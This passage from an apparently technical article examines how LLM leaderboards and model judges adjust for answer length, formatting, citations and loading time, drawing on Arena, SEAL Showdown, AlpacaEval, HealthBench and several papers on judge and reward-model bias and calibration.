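Opus 4 with thinking and Opus 4 without it were tied before adjustment, but afterwards the thinking version was five places lower. Scale AI's broader conclusion that thinking brings little benefit in everyday conversation doesn't depend on the adjustment, since the thinking versions had no advantage in the unadjusted ranking. But thinking looks harmful in the published ranking only because of the adjustment.

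Few people enjoy waiting, so one would expect a negative coefficient on response time. A positive one suggests that response time is a proxy for something else people value, which may be better answers to difficult prompts. In Scale AI's direct comparisons of Claude models with and without thinking, thinking helped on difficult prompts and made little difference on easier ones. A thinking model presumably also takes longest on difficult prompts, so it would win most often when it is slowest, even if users ignored response time.

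For example, suppose that users don't care about waiting. On easy prompts, a thinking model answers 5 seconds later than the version without thinking and wins half the votes. On hard prompts, it answers 25 seconds later and wins 65%. A regression with one strength and one slope for loading time fits both results exactly. It predicts that the thinking model would win only 46% of the votes at equal loading times, although it did at least as well as the other version on both kinds of prompt. The slope for loading time includes the benefit of thinking, so adjusting for loading time removes that benefit.

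The coefficient's sign can't prove this explanation. If users treat a long wait as evidence of quality, the votes would look the same, but the coefficient would measure a bias and the deduction would be right. The effect of length could also be nonlinear. Longer answers take longer to load, so if the regression fits a straight line to length, the coefficient on loading time could pick up part of length's effect.

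A coefficient with the expected sign could also have been wrong. Suppose users dislike waiting enough to lower the log-odds of winning by 0.05 per second, while the benefit of thinking raises them by 0.03 for each second of delay. The estimated coefficient would be −0.02, which looks sensible but understates the effect of waiting by 0.03. The positive coefficient for length attracts less suspicion because it has the expected sign, but it comes from the same kind of regression and can also include credit for quality.

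Comparing models at equal loading times is useful because speed depends partly on a provider's servers, which can change from month to month, and a company may plan to run a model on faster hardware. But if a model thinks before it answers, the thinking causes much of the delay. Anyone estimating how that model would do without the delay has to specify whether it would still do the thinking.

Loading time is easier to test than length because a site can randomly delay answers by a few seconds without changing their text. If the delayed answers won more often, Scale AI's explanation would be right. Otherwise, the positive coefficient would reflect the quality of slow answers, and the ranking should not adjust for loading time.

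### Position and earlier turns

Some terms in these regressions carry no such risk, because they describe the contest rather than the answer. Arena added two in May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Since March, it had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models, and it found two biases in the votes. Visitors favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its maker had also made the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena now includes a term for each bias in its rankings of text, vision, search and document answers.

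Neither the term for position nor the term for a shared company can take away credit for a good explanation, and the second corrects a more serious problem. In an ordinary chat the visitor picks the model, so popular companies supply more of the earlier turns. Suppose that half of these chats begin with a model from one large company, and that sharing a company with the earlier turns adds 0.2 to a model's strength. Without a term for the shared company, the large company's models would gain 0.1 on average in these contests, or about 17 points on the leaderboard scale, because of the company's popularity and not the quality of their answers. A small laboratory's models would gain almost nothing.

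Calling the advantage a bias is still a judgment. LMArena had noticed something similar in votes from April to July 2025, when the site let visitors continue a conversation after voting and showed the winning answer to the next pair of models. Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds than in the first, but the drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash was much smaller when the previous answer had come from a Gemini model. Perhaps a model continues more smoothly from text that resembles its own. That would benefit someone who uses one company's models throughout, but the adjusted score leaves it out. The adjusted score instead describes how well a model takes over a conversation that another company's model began, which is different but clearly defined. The adjustment also doesn't control for any feature of the model's own answer, so it doesn't confuse such features with quality.

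Scale AI's regression has a comparable term, which indicates which answer came from the model the user was already talking to. The regression also has a term for loading time, and readers can't tell from the published scores how much each of these two terms contributed.

### Why search is an exception

Arena runs a separate leaderboard for models that search the web before they answer. On 26 August 2025, it stopped applying style control there by default. Arena said style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and that it would use the plain Bradley-Terry model while it studied them.

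Miroyan, Wu and colleagues had already found signs of this in *Search Arena* (2025), using about 12,000 votes from the spring of that year. The coefficient for length was 0.334 over all prompts but only 0.156 for prompts that asked for a single fact. Answers to those prompts averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for requests for analysis. If the two coefficients are on the same scale, an adjustment based on the overall figure would deduct about 58 points for a length advantage of one standard deviation, although voters who asked for a fact had rewarded that advantage with only about 27. A leaderboard with one coefficient for length therefore adjusts too much for some kinds of prompt and too little for others.

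Search answers also have citations, which ordinary answers mostly lack. Voters preferred answers with more of them (coefficient 0.209). Miroyan and colleagues then checked the quality of the citations in 800 conversations. They had language models split each answer into claims and judge whether the cited page supported each claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it.

| Type of citation | Coefficient |
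|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
| Contradicts the claim | Not statistically significant |

Voters apparently rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as useful ones. Researchers have rarely measured superficial features separately from useful content in this way. Adjusting for the total number of citations would take credit away from well-sourced answers, but an evaluator could avoid this by adjusting only for irrelevant citations, as in the earlier worked example where padding could be measured directly. The estimate of 0.27 may still be too high, because an answer that makes more claims has more places for citations of every kind, and voters may have liked the extra claims.

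Miroyan and colleagues describe all of these associations as correlational, but they did randomise citation style. The site displayed citations either in a standard format or in the style of the model's provider, and the choice had no significant effect on the votes. Because the style was assigned at random, answer quality does not confound this result.

The decision about style control matters because search scores are close together. In Arena's (2026) search ranking for 25 February, nine points separated third place from sixth. As of late October 2026, Arena had not announced a return to style control for search. The search scores include the newer terms for position and shared company, but they are not adjusted for the style of the answers.

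Arena's changelog, which goes back to July 2025, records no similar exception for the other leaderboards. The announcement about search implies that style control was already the default for ordinary chat. An exchange on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, also suggests this. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a user named andreferretti reported that a model in the top ten on Arena's website was missing from the style-controlled text table that Arena publishes on Hugging Face. A member of Arena's staff treated this as a fault and added the model. The evidence for vision and document answers is weaker, so anyone who compares scores across Arena's leaderboards should check which adjustments each one includes.

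### When headings and lists help

Adjusting for formatting is easier to defend than adjusting for length, because a writer can often add or remove formatting without changing the content. But formatting can also help the reader when it matches a structure that the content already has and the reader needs. A numbered list makes a procedure easier to follow, and headings help someone find one part of a long answer. The same headings would only break up a 168-word reply to a factual question.

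A count of headings doesn't show whether the reader needs them. Arena's formula makes this worse because it doesn't adjust the difference in headings for the length of the answer. An answer with one heading against a rival with none gets the largest possible difference, 1, whether the answer is 100 words long or 2,000. Ten headings against five gets only 0.33. The first heading in a short answer, which is often decoration, therefore counts the same as the first heading in a long one, where the reader may need it.

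Within a single type of task, formatting can improve some answers and be out of place in others. Miroyan and colleagues put two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without web search, into the regular chat arena. Overall the two did about equally well. On prompts asking for a summary, translation or rewrite, voters leaned towards the version without search, whose answers more often had headings and lists (74% against 56%). Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual level. If the preference is real, voters could have been rewarding either kind of formatting. Headings make the summary of a long report easier to use, but they don't belong in the translation of a paragraph that had none.

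Voters may also disagree about formatting. A single coefficient for headings then averages the preferences of people who want them and people who find them irritating. Subtracting that average leaves a score that fits neither group especially well.

In SEAL Showdown, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text with no Markdown. Scale AI used their answers without reformatting them, and both models ranked low. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth, but also adjusting for length and loading time returned it to ninth.

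Whether to adjust o3's score for formatting depends on how the model will be used. If a developer connects it to a chat window without further instructions, users will see plain text, so the unadjusted score is the relevant one. A developer who is willing to add a sentence asking for Markdown needs to know how o3 would score with formatting. The adjusted score is a poor guide to this because it estimates the value of formatting mostly from other models' answers, where a list may have won votes because the answer contained a useful set of steps. Asking o3 for Markdown and collecting new votes would measure this directly. Scale AI chose not to prompt the models for formatting, but it recognised that the plain text might distort the results and said it would study the effect further.

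## Editing answers while holding content fixed

An evaluator can test whether formatting or length affects a judge's verdict by changing only that feature of an answer and seeing whether the verdict changes. This avoids inferring the effect from answers that also differ in other ways. If the edit doesn't change the substance, any change in the verdict is the judge's response to style.

In the earlier example of substance and padding, each unit of padding raised the judge's verdict by 0.5, but the regression slope on length was 0.75 because longer answers also had more substance. Adding a unit of padding to an existing answer would raise the verdict by the correct 0.5. This method works only if the experimenter knows what the edit changed, since mistakenly cutting a unit of substance would lower the verdict by 1.

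### Padding answers and cutting them short

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) had five models judge pairs of original and edited answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178 by elaborating without adding facts, so the extra length should be worthless. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length, so the extra length of the originals should be valuable.

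| Judge | Net preference for the longer version (expansion) | Chose the complete answer (truncation) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The net preference is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The truncation test alone provides little evidence of bias, since a judge that only counted words would always choose the complete answer. Together, the two tests suggest that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 prefer complete answers to truncated ones without favouring padded ones, while Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro favour the longer version in both tests.

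With just 50 pairs and no ties, a judge choosing at random would have a net preference beyond ±0.28 about one time in twenty, so only the top two scores clearly differ from zero. The scores also depend on the judge's instructions. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's net preference rose to +0.26 and Claude's to +0.06. Reasoning may have made these judges more biased, or it may have helped them notice something useful in the expansions. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the text meant to be longer came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so in those 16 the longer answer was the original, not a padded version of the shorter one.

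Mathematics makes the content easier to check, because a solution's final answer is right or wrong whatever its length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model solve grade-school problems 100 times each. For each problem, they kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). They also had the model write a wordier version of the correct solution (477 words). They then tested five reward models. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the wordier version.

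All five judges showed a length bias, but not in the same direction. An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance on solutions of ordinary length, yet usually chose the correct solution when it was the wordy one, so its apparent skill came from a preference for length. Several newer reward models chose the correct solution less often when it was wordy, so they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for wordiness, and seem to have overcorrected. Penalizing length in these judges' scores would make their bias worse. An evaluator should therefore test a judge before applying a length correction designed for another.

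### Bold text, lists and emoji

Some formatting edits hold content fixed better than any change in length does. Removing bold type, for example, changes no words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers from seven models and removed one feature at a time, making 200 pairs per feature. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win.

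| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |

All five judges preferred bold text. GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge, preferred it about nine times in ten, and AlpacaEval's length correction has no term for bold. The figures for links and lists are harder to interpret, because removing a link to a source or a list of steps can make an answer less useful.

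OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases, though not formatting ones. Its preference for bold is weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists is stronger. A judge that has been debiased for some features still needs testing for others.

A judge's preference for formatting may not be a bias if readers share it. Soumik compared the five judges with two people on 30 pairs of answers that had the same content, once in Markdown and once in plain prose. The people chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The last two figures are low partly because those judges sometimes declared a tie, which neither person did. When they picked a winner, Llama chose Markdown about 96% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, the same rate as the people.

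This comparison suggests that four of the judges favor Markdown more than readers do, but the human evidence comes from only two people, Soumik and a volunteer, who agreed on just 53% of the pairs. Soumik puts the margin of error at 13 percentage points, so the human rate could be as high as 70%. That is still below the rates for all four judges, but the margin doesn't cover the possibility that these two people have unusual tastes.

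The judges' preference for Markdown also depends on the subject. Across all 50 of Soumik's Markdown pairs, each shown in both orders, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro always chose Markdown for mathematics. For creative writing, Claude had no net preference and Gemini's was only +0.25. Soumik suggests that the judges may be responding to a real gain in readability on technical questions. Thirty pairs are too few to show whether people would also want more formatting on those questions.

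Style does the most harm when it outweighs a difference in substance. Zhang and colleagues found cases where bold text led GPT-4 to prefer the answer with worse content. They also cite Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, whose evaluators sometimes preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The grammar result is the clearer sign of bias, because a grammatical mistake rarely matters much to the reader, while an answer that is too short may leave out what the user needed.

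### Information mass and answers of matched length

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) studied why judges prefer longer answers. They propose that a judge's view of an answer's quality depends on the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length.

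To separate the two, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 different instructions and had it compare the resulting answers with its ordinary ones. An answer pasted three times was three times as long but had no new information, and it lost more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, although their information mass was similar to that of the ordinary answers. Detailed answers without these defects won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often.

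They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information. Users often want that information, which is a reason for caution about removing the effect of length. Information mass also isn't the same as substance, because entropy can't distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless think a fair comparison should hold length equal, and they built AdapAlpaca to do so. GPT-4 answers each AlpacaEval instruction five times, once in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge then compares a tested model's answer with the GPT-4 answer from the same range.

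In the notation used earlier, with A as the baseline and B as the tested model, this comparison corresponds to

E[Y(B, L(B))] − E[Y(A, L(B))]

This effect compares the two models at the tested model's length, whereas Pearl's natural direct effect compares them at the baseline's length. In the earlier table of scores at 100 and 400 words, the natural direct effect was 0, but this effect is 8 − 6 = 2. It counts how much better B uses 400 words than A would, but not B's choice to write 400 words. Adding the natural indirect effect of 1, which is what A would gain from writing at B's length, gives the total effect of 3.

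To check the benchmark, Hu and colleagues had 25 people who work with language models in the tech industry compare answers, with five assigned to each part of the data. The table shows percentage win rates for GPT-4 under three instructions. "Quality enhancement" asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Instruction | People, ordinary baseline | GPT-4 judge, ordinary baseline | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, matched baseline | GPT-4 judge, matched baseline |
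|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The human figures for the matched baseline are a fairer standard for length-controlled AlpacaEval than those in the first column, though the two methods equalise length differently. Hu and colleagues consider length-controlled AlpacaEval unreliable because its figures are far from those in the first column, but the people who produced those figures saw answers of unequal length, while the correction estimates what would happen at equal length. Compared with the matched-baseline figures, the regression is about 6 points too high for concise answers, 2 points too low for detailed ones and more than 9 points too low for quality enhancement. The regression removed the whole benefit of the quality enhancement instruction,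 but people still preferred the answers it produced 59% of the time when the baseline answers were similar in length.

The people also judged concise answers more harshly than GPT-4 did, which doesn't fit the usual view that model judges overvalue length and people don't. The people may also have been biased toward longer answers, or the concise answers may have left out too much.

AdapAlpaca also shows how much of a training method's benefit remains when answers are matched for length. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, made the Tülu 2 models' answers about 80 words longer. It raised the largest model's win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, and the smallest model's by 4.7 and 3.2. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra length inflated the gains, but this assumes that the extra words were padding.

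### An edit rarely changes one thing

GPT-4 writes each of AdapAlpaca's baseline answers from scratch to a word limit instead of editing a single text, much as the models did under Dubois and colleagues' verbosity prompts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a given length may change its meaning or quality.

*A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured such side effects. The researchers asked three models to answer in one of 12 styles, and had Qwen3-8B compare each styled answer with a neutral one on all 12 qualities. Answers from models told to be concise seemed more expert than neutral answers 25.6% of the time and more helpful 23.2% of the time. Models told to be efficient also usually wrote shorter answers, but these seemed more expert 37.8% of the time and more helpful 33.8% of the time. Two instructions that shorten answers can therefore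 have quite different effects on how helpful the answers seem.

Asking for both qualities didn't solve the problem. When Cho and colleagues told Llama 3 only to be concise, its answers seemed more concise than neutral ones 81% of the time but more expert only 28% of the time. When they told it to be concise and expert, its answers seemed more expert 71% of the time but more concise only 48% of the time, so the gain in concision had more or less disappeared. Some of the lost expertise may exist only in the ratings, because the judge, Qwen3-8B, might rate longer answers as more expert, but either way an instruction to be concise doesn't change length alone.

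Smaller edits are easier to make without changing an answer's content. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had a language model slightly lengthen or shorten answers to 4,500 benchmark questions, mostly by adding or removing explanatory and transitional phrases. On a scale from 1 to 10, Llama 3.1 8B, acting as the judge, gave the original answers an average of 5.84, the lengthened ones 6.00 and the shortened ones 5.24. Shortening lowered the average score almost four times as much as lengthening raised it, a difference that a regression with a single linear term for length would miss.

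Xu and colleagues then had six computer science graduate students compare 250 edited answers with the originals to see whether the edits had changed the quality. Three students rated each pair on a five-point scale, where 3 means equally good. The edited answers averaged 2.94 for overall quality, 2.96 for completeness and 3.01 for factual consistency. Each average was statistically equivalent to 3, within a margin of 0.30.

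That margin is wide enough that a real loss of quality as large as the judge's penalty could have passed the test, if the two scales are at all comparable. The margin covers 7.5% of the distance from 1 to 5, while the judge's penalty of 0.60 for shortened answers covers 6.7% of the distance from 1 to 10. The averages are much closer to 3 than the test requires, which is better evidence that the judge overreacted. But Xu and colleagues don't report whether the students rated lengthened answers, shortened answers or a mixture. In a mixture, a gain from the longer versions could hide a loss from the shorter ones.

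Clean edits also have the disadvantage of being small. Two models' answers can differ by hundreds of words, and a judge that ignores a few extra phrases may still give a higher score for three extra paragraphs. Larger edits like Soumik's expansions are closer to the differences between real models, but it is harder to be sure they leave the substance unchanged.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, accept that rewriting introduces unwanted changes and try to cancel them out. To measure the effect of length on a reward model, a language model first shortens a long answer and then lengthens the shortened version. The estimate compares the two rewrites and ignores the original:

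effect of length = reward(shortened, then lengthened) − reward(shortened)

If the original answer is short, the rewriter lengthens it and then shortens it. The estimate is again the reward for the long rewrite minus the reward for the short one.

For example, suppose that a reward model adds 0.3 points for length and 0.5 for tidy prose, and that the rewriter always tidies the prose. A long, untidy answer scores 5. The shortened version loses 0.3 for length and gains 0.5 for tidiness, so it scores 5.2. Comparing it with the original suggests that length lowers the score by 0.2. A second rewrite restores the length and keeps the prose tidy, so it scores 5.5. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of length, 0.3.

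The cancellation works only if the unintended changes follow the same pattern in both directions and the reward for them simply adds to the reward for the feature under study. Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should have no effect on reward, whether a film review begins with a vowel or a consonant. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews to change the opening letter. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so comparing originals with single rewrites made an opening vowel appear to lower the reward, and this apparent effect grew with the number of typos. Comparing two rewrites gave an effect near zero regardless of the number of typos.

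In a second test, they estimated the effect of length on a classifier that detects positive sentiment, whose output should depend little on length. They selected film reviews so that the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The effect estimated by simply comparing long and short reviews rose with this artificial correlation, but the double rewrite again gave an effect near zero.

Reber and colleagues estimated a much smaller effect of length on the scores of leading reward models than simple comparisons had shown. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of those comparisons. If so, long answers scored well with these models mostly because of other features that tend to accompany length, which may include substance.

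Length, however, is a hard case for the first assumption. A rewriter can add or remove a typo without changing the content, but shortening an answer deletes content and lengthening it requires inventing some. Suppose a long answer contains a worked example. The first rewrite drops it, and the second fills the space with general remarks. The estimate then measures how the general remarks affect the reward model's score, and the worked example plays no part. This is useful to an evaluator who wants to know how a judge treats padding. But if the rewriter fills the space with helpful detail, the estimate includes the effect of that detail as well as the effect of length. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for the quality of a rewrite, and recommend reading the rewrites.

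### A judge's response and a model's padding

Even perfect edits measure only how a judge responds to padding. Correcting a model's score also requires knowing how much of its usual length is padding. In the earlier example, an evaluator who knew from edits that padding was worth 0.5, but otherwise knew only each model's length, would deduct the same amount from B1, which added only substance, as from B2, which added only padding.

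An evaluator could edit the tested models' own answers instead. If an editor removed everything that didn't help the user, the number of words removed would estimate each model's padding. The estimate would depend on the editor's view of what helps, and evaluating the original answers already involved that difficulty. Padding also comes in different forms. Soumik warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash's filler may not resemble human wordiness, and it may not resemble another model's padding either.

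### Training judges on edited answers

If a judge gave no credit for padding, an evaluator wouldn't need to know how much padding a model writes. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the preference from inside a reward model. They averaged the model's internal activations for wordy correct solutions and for concise correct ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations, h, before the model computed its reward:

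new h = h − (p · h)p

This reduced the length bias on mathematics problems, both in reward models that favoured wordiness and in those that penalised it, without lowering their accuracy on the concise solutions. The evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which way the bias runs. But the direction contains whatever distinguishes the wordy solutions from the concise ones, which could include clearer explanation as well as length.

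Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, retrain the reward model on edited pairs instead. They start with two answers, A and B, where the reward model prefers the longer one, A. They make several versions of each answer that keep its meaning but match the other's length, and use a classifier to filter out any whose meaning has changed. If the reward model reverses its preference in more than half of the new comparisons, they conclude that it had chosen A for its length. With five versions of each answer, for instance, six reversals out of ten would be enough.

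Kim and colleagues then add two kinds of pair to the training data. One contains B and the shortened A, with B marked as better. The other contains the original A and a version of the same length with worse content, with the original marked as better. They report that the retrained reward model has less length bias and that models trained with it write more concise answers.

Their method assumes that an edit can change length without changing content, and that any preference between equally long answers reflects content. Zhang and colleagues' results make the second assumption doubtful, because a judge can also choose between equally long answers by their bold text. The first assumption fails if shortening A removes a useful example, and the judge's switch to B is then a sound judgment about a damaged answer, not a sign of length bias. The new training label may still be right, since B may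 well be better than the damaged A, but that doesn't mean B was better than the original A.

In both of these pairs, the edited answer is marked as worse. If most of the added data follows this pattern, the reward model could learn to recognise edited text instead of judging content. Pairs in which a lengthened B beats A would counteract this, so the balance between the two kinds of pair matters. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model can pick up a pattern like this from very little data. When they added pairs favouring bold text, equal to 0.7% of the training set, the reward model's preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88%.

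## Checking adjusted scores against outside measures of quality

Editing answers can show what a judge rewards, but to find out whether long answers deserve their higher scores, an evaluator needs another measure of quality that isn't subject to the judge's biases. This could be whether a program passes its tests, how medical advice scores on a physician's checklist, or whether customer support solved the problem. The evaluator grades a sample of ordinary answers this way and checks whether length still predicts the grade among answers from the same model to the same prompt. If it does, length carries information about quality, and a full length correction removes some of that information.

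The comparison has to be between answers from the same model to the same prompt. Hard questions tend to get longer answers and more mistakes, so pooling prompts could make length look harmful even if a longer answer to the same question is usually better. An evaluator can avoid this by sampling several answers from each model to each prompt, subtracting the model's average length and grade for that prompt from those of each answer, and fitting a line to the differences.

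### Removing only the excess

In the example of substance and padding, an outside measure that counts only substance rises by 0.5 per unit of length, while the judge's score rises by 0.75. Deducting only the extra 0.25 gives a score of 0.75 to B1, which adds a unit of substance, and 0.25 to B2, which adds a unit of padding. Both scores are then off by 0.25, compared with a largest error of 0.5 in the raw scores and 0.75 after a full correction. But the gap between the two models is still 0.5, when it should be 1.

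An evaluator with graded answers can do better than a deduction, by using the judge's score and the length together to predict the outside measure. In this example the prediction is perfect:

substance = 2 × verdict − length

The adjustment gives B1 a score of 2 − 1 = 1 and B2 a score of 1 − 1 = 0. This works because the judge gives padding half credit while the word count includes it in full, so the two numbers together show how much padding an answer contains.

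Real judges are less consistent than this. Suppose the verdicts also contain random error with a quarter of the variance of substance. The best prediction is then two thirds of the verdict, with no weight on length, and the scores become 0.67 for B1 and 0.33 for B2. If the error has as much variance as substance, the best prediction puts positive weight on length, because length now predicts substance better than the verdict does. B1 then scores 0.56 and B2 0.44, which leaves little difference between them.

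Grading some of each model's own answers fixes this. With the smaller random error, the grades would show that the predictions are 0.33 too low for B1 and 0.33 too high for B2. Correcting each model's predictions by their average error then gives 1 for B1 and 0 for B2.

### Calibrating a judge to trusted labels

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) turn this idea into a procedure in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a trusted but expensive source (the "oracle") labels a small share of them. They then fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected labels. The curve never falls as the score rises, and it preserves the average label. To use length as well, they first combine score and length into a single index that predicts the label, then fit the curve to the answers' ranks on that index.

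They describe length as a confounder that this step removes, but the procedure does not compare models at equal length. It uses length only to help predict the label. If a model's long answers get good labels, those labels still raise its estimate, so the estimate remains a total effect, measured in trusted labels instead of the judge's scores.

To test the procedure, they took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and collected answers from five configurations:

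- Llama 3.3 70B
- the same model with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a deliberately confusing and unhelpful model

GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the labels. The figures are averages over a range of sample sizes and shares of labelled answers.

| Method | Pairs of models in the right order | Typical error in a model's score (0–1 scale) |
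|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated on the judge's score | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Calibrated on score and length | 94.4% | 0.026 |

Most of the benefit of calibration came without including length. Adding length improved the ranking of the models by 2.6 points but made their scores slightly less accurate. The ranking gain is hard to interpret because one of the ten pairs is the same model with two random seeds, so there is no real difference to detect. With labels for 5% of about 5,000 answers per model, the calibration procedure put 99% of pairs in the right order at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every answer.

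The more useful part for length correction is a check on whether a curve fitted to one model's answers also suits another's. Landesberg and Narayan call this a transport test. For each model, the average of

label − predicted label

should be zero. They point out that the test can fail even when the prompts are identical, because a new model may write in a style that the judge overrates. They recommend 50 to 200 labels per model. The curve from the original Llama model passed for three of the other four configurations. It failed for the unhelpful one, whose answers it overrated by 0.31 on average, and they advise against reporting an absolute score for a model that fails.

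An intentionally confusing model is easy to catch, but padding would usually cause a much smaller error. If the labels typically differ from the predictions by 0.2, the average difference over 100 labels has a standard error of 0.02, and a model that the curve overrates by 0.03 would usually pass. An error that size could put two closely matched models in the wrong order. The test also checks only the average, as Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge, so a curve that undervalues a model's worked examples and overvalues its rambling by the same amount would pass.

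The choice of which answers to label can also bias the estimates. In a separate experiment on about 10,000 of Arena's pairwise votes, lowering the share of wins in the labelled sample from about 51% to 30% made the estimates 0.14 too low, and raising it to 70% made them 0.14 too high. An evaluator who sends only the longest or most doubtful answers to experts could cause a similar distortion.

A bigger problem with the main experiment as evidence about quality is that GPT-5 is itself a language model. If its scoring favors long answers, calibration will make the cheap judge's scoring favor them by the same amount. The 94.4% measures how well one model imitates another's ranking. Landesberg and Narayan say that in practice the labels would usually come from people or business outcomes, and they leave the choice of oracle outside their scope.

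The experiment on programming problems avoids this weakness because its labels came from unit tests, whose results don't depend on writing style. Among models that passed the transport test, calibration reduced the error by 32% to 84% when at least a tenth of the answers had labels. GPT-4o mini failed the transport test when it judged its own code, and the calibrated scores overrated that code by 0.065 on average.

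### Length penalties on expert rubrics

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) argues that the model judges used in alignment benchmarks give style more weight than substance. If so, agreement between two such judges is weak evidence that an answer is good. Medical benchmarks offer a better standard, because physicians can list what a good answer should contain before any model responds. A grader, usually another model, then checks the response against each item on this list, called a rubric.

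OpenAI's HealthBench works this way, but OpenAI still adjusts its scores for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that longer answers may be better when they add valuable information. It adds that longer answers also have more chances to satisfy a rubric, that needless length makes them less useful to patients and clinicians, and that developers could use length to inflate scores. An answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. On the main version of HealthBench, the adjustment subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above that length and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

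| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |

The length adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first to last. Because OpenAI publishes all three columns, readers can try other penalties. At half the penalty rate, GPT-5 would lead with about 60.4, and GPT-5.1 would be level with GPT-5.5 in the middle of the table, at about 57.5. GPT-5.1's rank therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the penalty for its extra 2,200 characters.

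On HealthBench Professional, which covers requests from clinicians, the same eight models rank in the same order with or without the length adjustment. GPT-5.6 Sol is first, scoring 64.1 before the adjustment and 60.5 after, and GPT-5.1 is last.

The newer GPT-6 Astra shows both situations. In figures that OpenAI corrected on 22 September 2026, it leads HealthBench Professional on both its raw and adjusted scores. On the main HealthBench, its raw score of 56.9 is below GPT-5.5's 58.4, but its adjusted score of 58.3 is above GPT-5.5's 56.5. Whether Astra gives better health advice than GPT-5.5 on this benchmark therefore depends on the penalty.

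The length penalty ranges from 0.20 points per 500 characters on one version of HealthBench to 3.92 on another. If it were meant to reflect the value of readers' time, the rates should be similar, because 500 characters take about as long to read on each version. The rates look more like estimates of how strongly each version's score responds to length. If so, they include the credit for everything useful that longer answers contain, as the slope of 0.75 did in the worked example.

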